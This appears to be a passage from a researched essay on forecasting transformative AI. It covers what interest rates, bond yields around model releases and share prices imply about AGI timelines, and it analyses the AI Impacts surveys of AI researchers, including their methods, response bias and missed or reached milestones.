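Much larger commitments would be harder to explain without AGI. In the interview with Patel, Amodei estimated that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and could reach about 300 gigawatts in 2029, at a cost of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt each year. That would be $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, or roughly a quarter to a third of all American wages. Software that only helps people do their present jobs would be unlikely to earn that much. The companies would have to place most of the orders for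 that compute in 2027 and 2028, but their current guidance for 2027 implies growth well below the threefold annual increase Amodei described.

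## What interest rates and share prices say

A pension fund that lends to the American government for 30 years loses money if it misjudges those years, and it doesn't gain from optimism about AI as the executives who order data centres do. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that lenders would have been demanding much higher interest rates if they expected transformative AI soon. They concluded that either the technology was decades away or the bond market was badly wrong. Since then, long-term rates have tended to fall when AI companies release new models, which complicates the argument.

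### Why people who expect transformative AI should save less

The argument is that expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates (rates after expected inflation), whether investors think it will make everyone rich or kill them. People save so that they can spend later. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead by then has no reason to. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract the savings that remain.

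Economists express this with an equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + δ + θg

- **r** is the real interest rate.
- **ρ** is pure impatience, the extent to which people prefer spending now to spending later.
- **δ** is the yearly risk of extinction, which Chow and colleagues include in ρ.
- **θ** measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values another dollar half as much.
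- **g** is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

| Expectation | ρ | δ | θ × g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| 2% growth, 10% yearly risk of extinction | 1% | 10% | 2% | 13% |
| 30% growth | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |

Economic growth of 30% a year is a common threshold for "explosive" growth caused by AI. In the data Chow and colleagues collected, real interest rates never went above 5%.

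To account for investors' uncertainty, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some probability of arriving each year. The economy grows at 1.8% a year until AI arrives, when there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. They used the model to calculate how much each timeline should add to the 30-year real interest rate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
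|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's 2022 forecast) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

For the shortest timelines, the increase in the interest rate is close to the yearly probability of transformative AI. A 13% chance each year, which adds up to about 50% over five years, raises the rate by 13 percentage points. If transformative AI arrives before a loan is repaid, the lender will be either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. Lenders therefore want compensation for that possibility, much as they do for the risk of default. The modelled rate depends little on which of the two outcomes investors expect. With Cotra's timeline, it is 5.8% if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to cause extinction.

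Actual rates were far lower. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of less than ten years.

The evidence against moderate timelines is weaker. Assuming no chance of transformative AI, the model predicts a real rate of 2.8%, 1.2 percentage points higher than the actual one. That error is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Chow and colleagues reply that the model is better at predicting changes in the rate than its level. But the actual rate already reflects investors' beliefs about AI, and nobody can observe what the rate would be without those beliefs.

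### Evidence from past growth forecasts

The argument also depends on whether real rates respond to expected growth in practice. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested this in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), using inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries. These bonds pay more when prices rise, so their yields measure real rates fairly directly. For a larger sample of up to 89 countries, they estimated real rates by subtracting professional forecasters' inflation expectations from the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds. They then compared both sets of real rates with the same forecasters' expectations of growth over ten years.

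Countries with expected growth one percentage point higher had real rates about 0.6 points higher in the inflation-linked data and 0.2 points higher in the larger sample. The team put more trust in its comparisons of changes within countries, where the real rate rose by an average of 0.53 points for each one-point rise in expected growth. At that ratio, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise rates by about 15 points. That increase would be easy to see, though it is roughly half of what the Ramsey rule gives with θ at 1.

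The data come from much smaller changes, though. The team excluded cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, and growth expectations explained at most 10% of the variation in rate changes. The paper claims that higher growth expectations cause higher rates, but the section meant to show this, using announcements of new patents, was unfinished in the 2023 version. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) cites several studies that found a modest or negative relationship between growth and real rates, though many used short-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation.

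There is almost no direct evidence of how extinction risk affects interest rates, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Both results suggest that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but neither study measures an effect on a country's interest rates.

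### Long timelines or a mistaken market

Chow and colleagues preferred the first of their two explanations for low rates, that transformative AI is a long way off. They relied on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect public information because anyone who notices a mistake can profit by trading on it. They cited the economist Armen Alchian, who worked out that the United States had used lithium in its secret hydrogen bomb tests of 1954 by noticing that shares in lithium producers had soared.

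If the bond market is underestimating the chance of short AI timelines, traders who expect them to raise interest rates could make very large profits by betting against long-term government debt, because bond prices fall when rates rise. A three-percentage-point rise in real rates would cut the value of one fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by about 60%. Chow and colleagues estimated that a rise of that size in long-term rates would reduce the value of American government bonds by at least $1 trillion. They found it hard to believe that professional traders would ignore such an opportunity.

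Several commenters on the post thought that traders could easily be failing to price in transformative AI. One argued that prices can only reflect what traders have thought about, and that hardly any trading firms had an estimate for transformative AI in their spreadsheets. Another pointed out that Jane Street, a trading firm where many staff know these arguments, does not make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off. A trader who correctly predicts transformative AI in 2035 may lose money until 2033, and clients usually withdraw their money long before then. Bets by a few investors willing to wait would barely move a market in which private investors hold about $17 trillion of bonds.

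The usual reply is that traders don't have to wait for AGI, because they can sell as soon as other investors change their minds. Investors' ignorance has also become a less convincing explanation since 2023, now that newspapers regularly report the AI companies' forecasts. Yet in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates.

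The commenters also argued about how well markets had handled Covid-19. American share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020. Some forum users had been stocking up since the start of that month and thought the market was weeks late. Others answered that the virus was not clearly spreading in several countries outside China until about 21 February, so investors had reacted as soon as the evidence was strong. If bond investors treat AGI the same way, rates will rise only once its effects are plain, which would be too late for a useful forecast.

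The winnings from a bet on AGI may also be worth little or nothing to the trader. A misaligned AI could kill everyone before rates rise, or AI could make everyone rich, so that the bet pays when the trader needs the money least. Chow and colleagues reply that people who expect either outcome can borrow and spend now instead. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year can borrow $10 for that year without interest and expect to repay $5 on average. But few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at anything close to the government's rate, so these beliefs have little influence on that rate.

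### Why rates might stay low even if AGI is near

A more basic objection is that people who expect transformative AI might save more. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. If AI led to a treatment that added 30 healthy years to a person's life, a dollar would be worth more after the breakthrough than before it, and people would save to afford the treatment. Decker concludes that falling interest rates could be a sign that AGI is coming.

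Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could cancel the effect of growth on rates, but not the effect of extinction risk. How much new goods would offset the effect of growth is an empirical question. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thinks that extra money has historically become less valuable to people as they get richer, and that new goods have slowed this decline but not reversed it. If that continues, rates should still rise before AGI, but by less than the Ramsey rule implies.

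People might also save to gain control of AI. Maresca (2025) models households that compete for wealth because it will determine who owns the AI systems that replace human workers. They accept lower returns on productive capital in exchange for a larger share of the future income from those systems. Even so, he finds that the prospect of transformative AI could push interest rates up well before the technology arrives.

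A later model by Maresca gives the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), economic growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. Shareholders collect most of the gains. People who depend on wages expect to lose income, so they want safe savings and accept a low return on bonds. The result depends on these workers, rather than the shareholders, setting the price of government bonds. Chow and colleagues had argued that inequality would matter less, because rich investors have the most influence on prices and would want to spend more now.

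Uncertainty can lower rates too. If consumption growth has variance V, the Ramsey rule gains another term:

r = ρ + δ + θg − ½θ²V

With θ at 2, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 4% adds four percentage points to the real rate. But if the standard deviation of growth also rises from 2% to 15%, the last term lowers the rate by about 4.4 points. Investors could therefore expect AI to double the growth rate and still accept slightly lower interest, because they also fear an outcome in which they would badly need their savings.

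Finally, many things other than AI affect real rates. A government with larger deficits usually has to pay investors more to hold the extra debt. In 2022 the American 30-year real rate rose by two points, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. They argue that explosive growth would have a much larger effect than such influences. That would be true if investors thought explosive growth was likely, but the 1.1-point effect of a 20% chance by 2043 would be too small to distinguish from the effects of other causes.

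AI can also raise rates by increasing demand for capital. In a 2024 newspaper column, the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that an AI boom would increase real rates because companies would want so much money for chips and other equipment. Since that spending can be profitable without AGI, a rise in rates wouldn't show that bond investors had come to expect AGI.

Real rates have risen since Chow and colleagues first wrote. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, an article by the large bond investor PIMCO, tracks the real rate that markets imply for a five-year period starting five years ahead. That rate has risen by about one percentage point since January 2023. If AI were the only cause and the simple model were right, investors would have raised their estimate of the yearly chance of transformative AI in that five-year period by about one percentage point. This increase is tiny compared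 with the AI Futures Project's forecasts. PIMCO also doubts that AI caused the rise, because the rate fell on the days when companies released new models.

### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi used AI model releases to separate AI's effect on bond yields from other influences. If investors learn something about AI's future when a company releases a model, yields should change around that date. The effects of other news should average out over many releases, unless that news tends to coincide with them.

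In their first study, Andrews and Farboodi examined 15 releases in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They measured how bond yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after. The bonds were ordinary US government bonds with maturities from one to 30 years, inflation-linked ones from five to 30 years, and corporate bonds. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates to see how often chance alone would produce such a result.

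The median yield fell by more than 0.1 percentage points for most types of bond and stayed lower for at least three weeks. Much of the fall came in the few days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model. The effect was clearest for long-term bonds. On random dates, changes as extreme as those observed occurred about 4% of the time for 30-year government bonds, both ordinary and inflation-linked, and 23% of the time for one-year bonds.

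However, ignoring direction, yields changed no more around releases than at other times. Andrews and Farboodi had expected unusually large movements both up and down, as some models impressed investors and others disappointed them. A consistent drift of normal size is harder to attribute to important news. The result held when they removed any single release, including GPT-4's, which came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. It was weaker when they used only the releases from 2024.

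In July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi published a revised study of 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, and yields again fell around them. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates produced a change this large about 4% of the time over the shorter window, but 13% over a window of 30 trading days on each side. A different test, which makes no assumption about how companies time their releases, gave 8% and 15%. These results are only suggestive evidence of a link between releases and lower yields.

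The revised study also classified releases as good or bad news about the pace of AI, using Metaculus forecasts of when a general AI system would arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly around the first group, with a corrected p-value below 1% over the shorter window, but did not change significantly around the second. Real rates therefore fell when AGI seemed to be getting closer, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts.

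### Why the direction is hard to read

In the simplest economic model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance. On that reading, each release in the revised study cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, for a total of 2.9 points over 30 releases. That estimate would have had to start at 2.9% or higher, but bond yields in 2022 were too low to fit a yearly chance of about 3%. The simple model therefore gives conflicting results for the level of yields and for their movements.

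Andrews and Farboodi consider three other explanations, all of which allow yields to fall because AI is progressing quickly:

- **Unequal gains:** people who hold bonds expect to lose income to AI, as in Maresca's later model.
- **More saving by the rich:** AI makes wealthy shareholders wealthier, and they save a large part of what they gain.
- **Safer government debt:** faster growth would improve the government's finances, so investors accept a lower return for lending to it.

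Their data provide some evidence against the third explanation. The cost of insurance against a US default barely changed around the releases, when it should have fallen if investors had come to see American debt as safer. PIMCO still thinks better fiscal expectations may be part of the cause, along with greater demand for safe assets.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were mildly good news. The Metaculus probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around the disappointing releases and 1.3 points around the others.

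Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that bond yields fell after companies released closed models, which they keep on their own computers, but rose after the release of open models, which anyone can download and run. This may be because investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI widely, so that more people expect to be richer and save less, while closed models concentrate the gains among a few companies' shareholders. However, there have been few major open releases, and other explanations are possible.

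People have drawn opposite conclusions from the first bond study. Marginal Revolution's blog post of the same title, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), answers "No", presumably because the simple model implies lower growth. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility seriously, since AI news seems to affect bonds that have no direct connection to AI. The revision improved the evidence for their conclusion, but that evidence concerns only whether investors react to AI. To estimate from this reaction when transformative AI will arrive, a forecaster would first need to know whether faster AI progress raises or lowers interest rates.

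### What share prices can add

An AI company's share price reflects the profits that investors expect from that company and how much they value money in the future. Chow and colleagues give four reasons why this makes it a poor measure of AI timelines.

The first problem is extinction. An investor who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to pay more for Nvidia's shares, so fear of AI lowers share prices while hope raises them. The second is that the company that builds AGI might not keep the profits. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns when the paper came out, and a government could tax or take over a company with that much power. The third is that this company may not be on the stock market. Someone who bought shares in carmakers in 1900 could not have bought Ford, which did not yet exist. This has become less of a problem for AI since Anthropic's shares began trading in November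 2026.

The fourth reason is that faster growth raises interest rates as well as profits, and higher rates make future profits worth less today. Suppose a company's profits grow as fast as the economy for ever, and investors want four points more than the real interest rate because shares are risky. The share price is then the yearly profit divided by (r + 4% − g). With ρ at 1% and no risk of extinction, the result depends on θ:

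| θ | Price at 2% growth | Price at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 times profits | 33 times profits |
| 1 | 20 times profits | 20 times profits |
| 2 | 14 times profits | 11 times profits |

Doubling the growth rate can therefore raise share prices, lower them or leave them unchanged. Economists disagree about θ. Those who study asset prices usually assume a value below 1, while macroeconomists often assume one above 1. A study of mortgage borrowers implies a value of about 10. An AI company's profits could grow much faster than the economy, which would make its shares more likely to rise, but the effect on the market as a whole would still be uncertain.

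A share price also combines the size of future profits with their timing and probability. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading. If investors want a 10% yearly return and receive no dividends, that price fits an expected value of $3.2 trillion in five years or $5.2 trillion in ten. It also fits a one-in-four chance of $12.9 trillion in five years and nothing otherwise. Some investors may also buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI, and so pay more than the expected profits alone would justify.

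Share prices are more informative about which companies investors expect to profit, as with lithium producers in 1954, and about how easily AI companies can raise money for more compute. Surprisingly, when Andrews and Farboodi applied their method to the S&P 500 index of large American companies and to Nvidia, neither moved much differently around model releases than around random dates, even when the Metaculus forecast for AGI had shifted to an earlier date.

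## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers four times when they expect AGI. This gives forecasters a date directly, whereas they need an economic model to derive one from bond yields or share prices. Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 to 2042. Their median for the full automation of labour (FAOL), which should arrive at about the same time, was still 2098.

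### How AI Impacts runs the surveys

AI Impacts individually invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. It doesn't share an open link to the survey, so it knows how many people it invited.

| Answers given | Invited | Answers analysed | Response rate | Results first published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | May 2017 |
| June to August 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | August 2022 |
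| October 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | January 2024 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | 10% | September 2026 |

The first two rounds covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. Authors from the new and original venues gave similar answers, so the wider pool probably doesn't explain why the forecast dates moved.

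Portfolio reports 2,052 replies in the latest round. The team dropped nearly a quarter of them because it had invited those respondents by mistake. AI Impacts calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had almost 1,200 more participants.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains how it tries to get replies from people who don't care much about the subject. It pays respondents $50, announces the survey in advance and sends many reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The team also tests its questions on volunteers, who say aloud what they think each one means. To keep the survey short, it gives each person a random selection of the questions.

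### From three answers to one curve

The gamma distribution that AI Impacts fits to each respondent's three answers has this form:

f(t) ∝ t^(k−1) × e^(−t/s)

Here f(t) is the relative chance that the milestone arrives t years from now, k sets the shape of the curve, and s stretches or compresses it in time. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 53. A curve with k = 1.5 and s = 17 years matches all three answers almost exactly and gives a probability for every year in between.

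The team averages these curves, and newspapers report the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year can be far from the average of the individual dates. If one researcher's median is ten years away and another's is 100, and both use the simplest curve (k = 1), their pooled median is 26 years away rather than 55. At 26 years, the first researcher gives an 84% chance that HLMI has arrived and the second gives 16%. Averaging the curves stops a few people who answer "a thousand years" from dominating the result, but the published date may not match the view of any typical researcher.

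The pooled forecast's margin of error shrank in 2023. Grace and colleagues point out that this was only because the sample was larger, not because the researchers agreed more.

### Tasks and occupations

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

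Published figures vary by a year or two. Portfolio gives 2059 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2022 round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, puts full automation of labor (FAOL) 122 years after 2016, or 2138.

The gap is surprising because a machine that is better at every task a surgeon performs is presumably a better surgeon. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

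Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause, and offer several candidates:

- Respondents may not see tasks and occupations as closely connected.
- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Respondents who got the FAOL question first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go.

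The assumption about disruption can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Suppose the HLMI forecast gives an 85% chance by 2116. Respondents would have to see about a 40% chance that some disaster stops the research first to bring that down to the 50% they gave FAOL by that year. The median respondent in 2023 gave only a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes from AI, so other disasters would have to account for nearly all of the difference.

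The warm-up questions are a more plausible explanation. Someone who has just tried to think of the last job a machine could do is likely to have a hard case in mind, perhaps a priest or a nursery teacher, while someone who reads "every task" may think of most tasks and ignore the rest. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and asked when AI would be able to do given shares of the tasks that people are paid for. The median respondent expected 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50. If the last few per cent take that long, a small difference in how strictly people read the question could shift their answer by decades.

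This probably accounts for part of the gap, but we can't tell how much. According to Portfolio, the team still thinks that differences in definition and wording may contribute to the gap in the latest round, and that its size is unexplained.

### Asking for a year or a probability

The HLMI dates combine answers to two versions of the question. AI Impacts asks half of the respondents in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 50 years. A person with a settled opinion should produce the same probability curve either way.

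In 2023, the median forecast was 17 years away among respondents who named years and 34 years away among those who named probabilities. If AI Impacts had asked only one version of the question, it would have reported about 2040 or about 2057 instead of 2047. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

Nobody has established why. People may treat the numbers in the question as a hint, so that a list running to 50 years makes 50 years seem a reasonable time to wait. A researcher who has to think of a year may instead start from the present and count forward. People may also be reluctant to give a high probability to anything so dramatic, whatever the year.

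Researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, which gives a less direct way to forecast a date. If someone has worked on speech recognition for ten years and thinks it has come a third of the way in that time, the rest would take another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years. Most respondents also said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, which would make the date earlier.

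In the same month, AI researchers put human-level AI 17, 19, 34 or 93 years away, depending on the question. Most of them probably hadn't worked out a date beforehand, since people who had would not give answers this far apart. Their expertise is in building AI systems, and only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

### Who answers

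Most of the people AI Impacts writes to don't reply. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who worry little about AI may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently. With a response rate of 10%, even a moderate difference would matter. If respondents give HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and everyone else would have said 40%, the whole population's average would be 41%. In the 2023 forecast, the probability rose by about two percentage points a year between 2027 and 2047, so a nine-point overestimate would put the median four or five years too early.

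AI Impacts argues that its response rates are normal. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the predicted rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. In the 2023 survey, about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered a question reached the end.

The team also looked up a large number of people who had not replied. Women, who made up only about a tenth of those invited, responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. In each round the team checked, this group expected HLMI sooner than researchers educated in North America did, so a full response from them would move the forecast date slightly earlier.

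These checks are more thorough than those in most surveys of AI researchers, but they mainly address a different concern, that people worried about extinction were especially likely to respond. AI Impacts answers that concern well by showing that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction or similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. For forecast dates, the evidence is limited to comparisons by sex, education and similar traits. People who share these traits can still differ in how much they expect from AI, and those who find the subject interesting may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on the survey.

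Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented for another reason. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team says these companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds people to survey. Someone who trains OpenAI's newest models may not have published a paper since joining.

People at AI companies tend to expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical that AI would set off explosive growth. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults and found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More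 than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Neither study measures how far company researchers differ from the academics in the AI Impacts sample, and Anthropic's staff include many people who aren't researchers.

Adding the missing researchers would change the pooled date only slightly. Suppose they should make up a tenth of the full sample and would give HLMI a 95% chance by 2042. The pooled probability for that year would rise from 50% to 54.5%, and the median would move a little over two years earlier. The more serious problem is that the survey gives equal weight to people who have used next year's model and people who have not. Company researchers deserve more weight if their inside knowledge outweighs their financial interest in the answer, but the survey can't show whether it does.

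Groups chosen for their interest in advanced AI differ much more from most AI researchers. One of the three conferences in the 2018 survey, HLAI, was about human-level AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that its attendees gave earlier dates and were more certain of them. The 2026 survey at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, had 59 respondents, all of whom already had reason to take such threats seriously. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a similar problem with interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative. Small groups like these may be better informed, but their average answers depend mostly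 on who takes part.

### Milestones that have come due

Nobody can check the accuracy of the HLMI forecasts yet, but AI Impacts also asks about narrower tasks (32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023), and some of the predicted dates have passed. The 2016 respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, or by the summer of 2026.

| Milestone | Round | 50% date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
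| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | Reached by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | about 2050 | Probably reached in 2025 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | about 2022 | Missed |
| Write simple Python code from a description | 2022 | about 2027 | Reached by 2024 |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | by 2028 | Probably reached by 2026 |
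| Fine-tune a language model without help | 2023 | by 2028 | Probably reached by 2026 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in November 2025 that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students in North America. The best student had scored 90. The result came about 25 years earlier than the 2016 forecast. AI has probably reached the website and language model milestones, but this is not certain because AI Impacts appoints no judge to decide when a milestone has been reached. Both are well within the length of programming task that the best-performing models METR has tested can complete.

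The Python milestone is the most awkward one for the researchers, because the 2023 survey put its date at 2025 and 80,000 Hours thinks AI may already have been able to do it when they answered. The survey's method may explain part of the error. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 on its list, whether or not AI could already do it, and the gamma distribution used for the forecasts covers only future dates. Even the answer of a respondent who thinks a task is already done therefore counts toward a future date. But the method can explain only a small part of a two-year error.

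Researchers expected slower progress in language, programming and mathematics than occurred, and faster progress in robotics. The researchers sampled in later rounds gave later dates than the 2016 sample for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare.

The definition of feasibility also makes scoring harder. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. A milestone may therefore be reached well before anyone demonstrates it, so the errors for milestones that arrived earlier than forecast are, if anything, larger than the table suggests. The lack of a demonstration is also weaker evidence that a forecast date was wrong. For laundry folding at a shop worker's speed, this evidence is still fairly convincing because companies have tried hard to build household robots.

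Advanced mathematics could be the researchers' largest forecasting error. In 2023, according to VentureBeat, they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In the 2024 round, the date for solving such a problem was about 2054, slightly later than before and 12 years after the date for HLMI. This order isn't strictly contradictory, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still need years to solve a problem that none of them has solved.

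In September 2026 OpenAI made a claim about one of these problems, the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In October it released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Other mathematicians still have to confirm that OpenAI has interpreted the theorems correctly. The Clay institute's rules require publication and then two years of scrutiny, so it can't award a prize for this work before late 2028. If the claim holds, the 2054 date was 28 years too late. Even if it fails, one of the lesser results may still count as solving a long-standing problem, because the survey's wording is loose.

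Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and also found that AI experts had expected too little, though they had done better than superforecasters. HLMI won't necessarily come earlier than the survey forecasts, because it covers every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house, and researchers have been too optimistic about physical tasks.

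### Twenty years away

Predictions of human-level AI have a reputation for staying about 20 years in the future. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 of them and found that the predicted dates clustered 15 to 25 years ahead. A date that far off is close enough to interest people but distant enough that few will hold the forecaster to it. If researchers choose dates for that reason, their predictions contain little information about AI.

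Armstrong and Sotala's data are too poor to show the clustering with any confidence. Most of the predictions were informal public statements, which they had to reduce to single years. People who think AI is centuries away seldom announce it, so a collection of public predictions will miss many late dates. The errors AI Impacts found in the analysis mainly affect its comparison of experts with non-experts, but the clustering comes from the same small collection.

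The AI Impacts surveys provide a cleaner test of whether researchers always say HLMI is "about 20 years" away. The estimated distance was 45 years in 2016, about 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The researchers have clearly been responding to something, though the last two figures fall inside Armstrong and Sotala's range. If researchers surveyed in 2030 still put HLMI 18 years away, that would be a reason to take the suspicion more seriously.

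### The level of the dates and the direction of change

A change between rounds is better evidence than any single date. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so wording that pushes answers later should do so in every round, and the effect should mostly cancel out when rounds are compared. The HLMI and FAOL dates, for example, are decades apart, but between 2022 and 2023 the time remaining fell by about 35% for both, from roughly 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL. By the end of 2024 it had fallen by another 25% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL.

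The shift in 2023 probably wasn't due to chance. Grace and colleagues calculate that, among respondents who named years, a difference as large as the one for HLMI would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times, and one as large as that for FAOL about once in 200. New respondents are also unlikely to have caused the shift, because those from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the old ones.

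Forecasts showed no clear trend before 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes the only check on whether the same people changed their minds, a 2019 survey that went back to some of the 2016 respondents whose forecasts *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported. Their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. New respondents in 2019 gave a date of 2060 for a slightly easier target, machines that can do "every or almost every task".

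The dates for narrower tasks also changed less than the HLMI date after ChatGPT. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. Faster progress on the surveyed tasks therefore can't fully explain the 13-year shift for HLMI. ChatGPT may have changed researchers' ideas about how general AI could become, or it may have made an early date sound less eccentric. Either would move the median, but only the first would be evidence about when HLMI will arrive.

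Forecasters who use all the available evidence shouldn't be able to guess which way their own next revision will go. If they expect to move to an earlier date next year, they already have a reason to move now. The forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier in each new round, by one year, then 13, then five. Three revisions are too few to prove that researchers react too slowly to new evidence, and the first was tiny. But together with the milestones that AI reached early, they make it reasonable to suspect that the 2042 date was somewhat later than the evidence supported when researchers gave it.

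The 2042 median comes from answers researchers gave in December 2024, before METR had measured a one-hour time horizon for any model. AI Impacts published the results 21 months later, when the best horizon was at least 16 hours. In the 14 months between the last two rounds, the median moved five years earlier. At that pace, it would have reached about 2034 by the day of publication. There is no good reason to assume the pace stayed the same, but a reader who treats 2042 as the current view of AI researchers could easily be wrong by several years.

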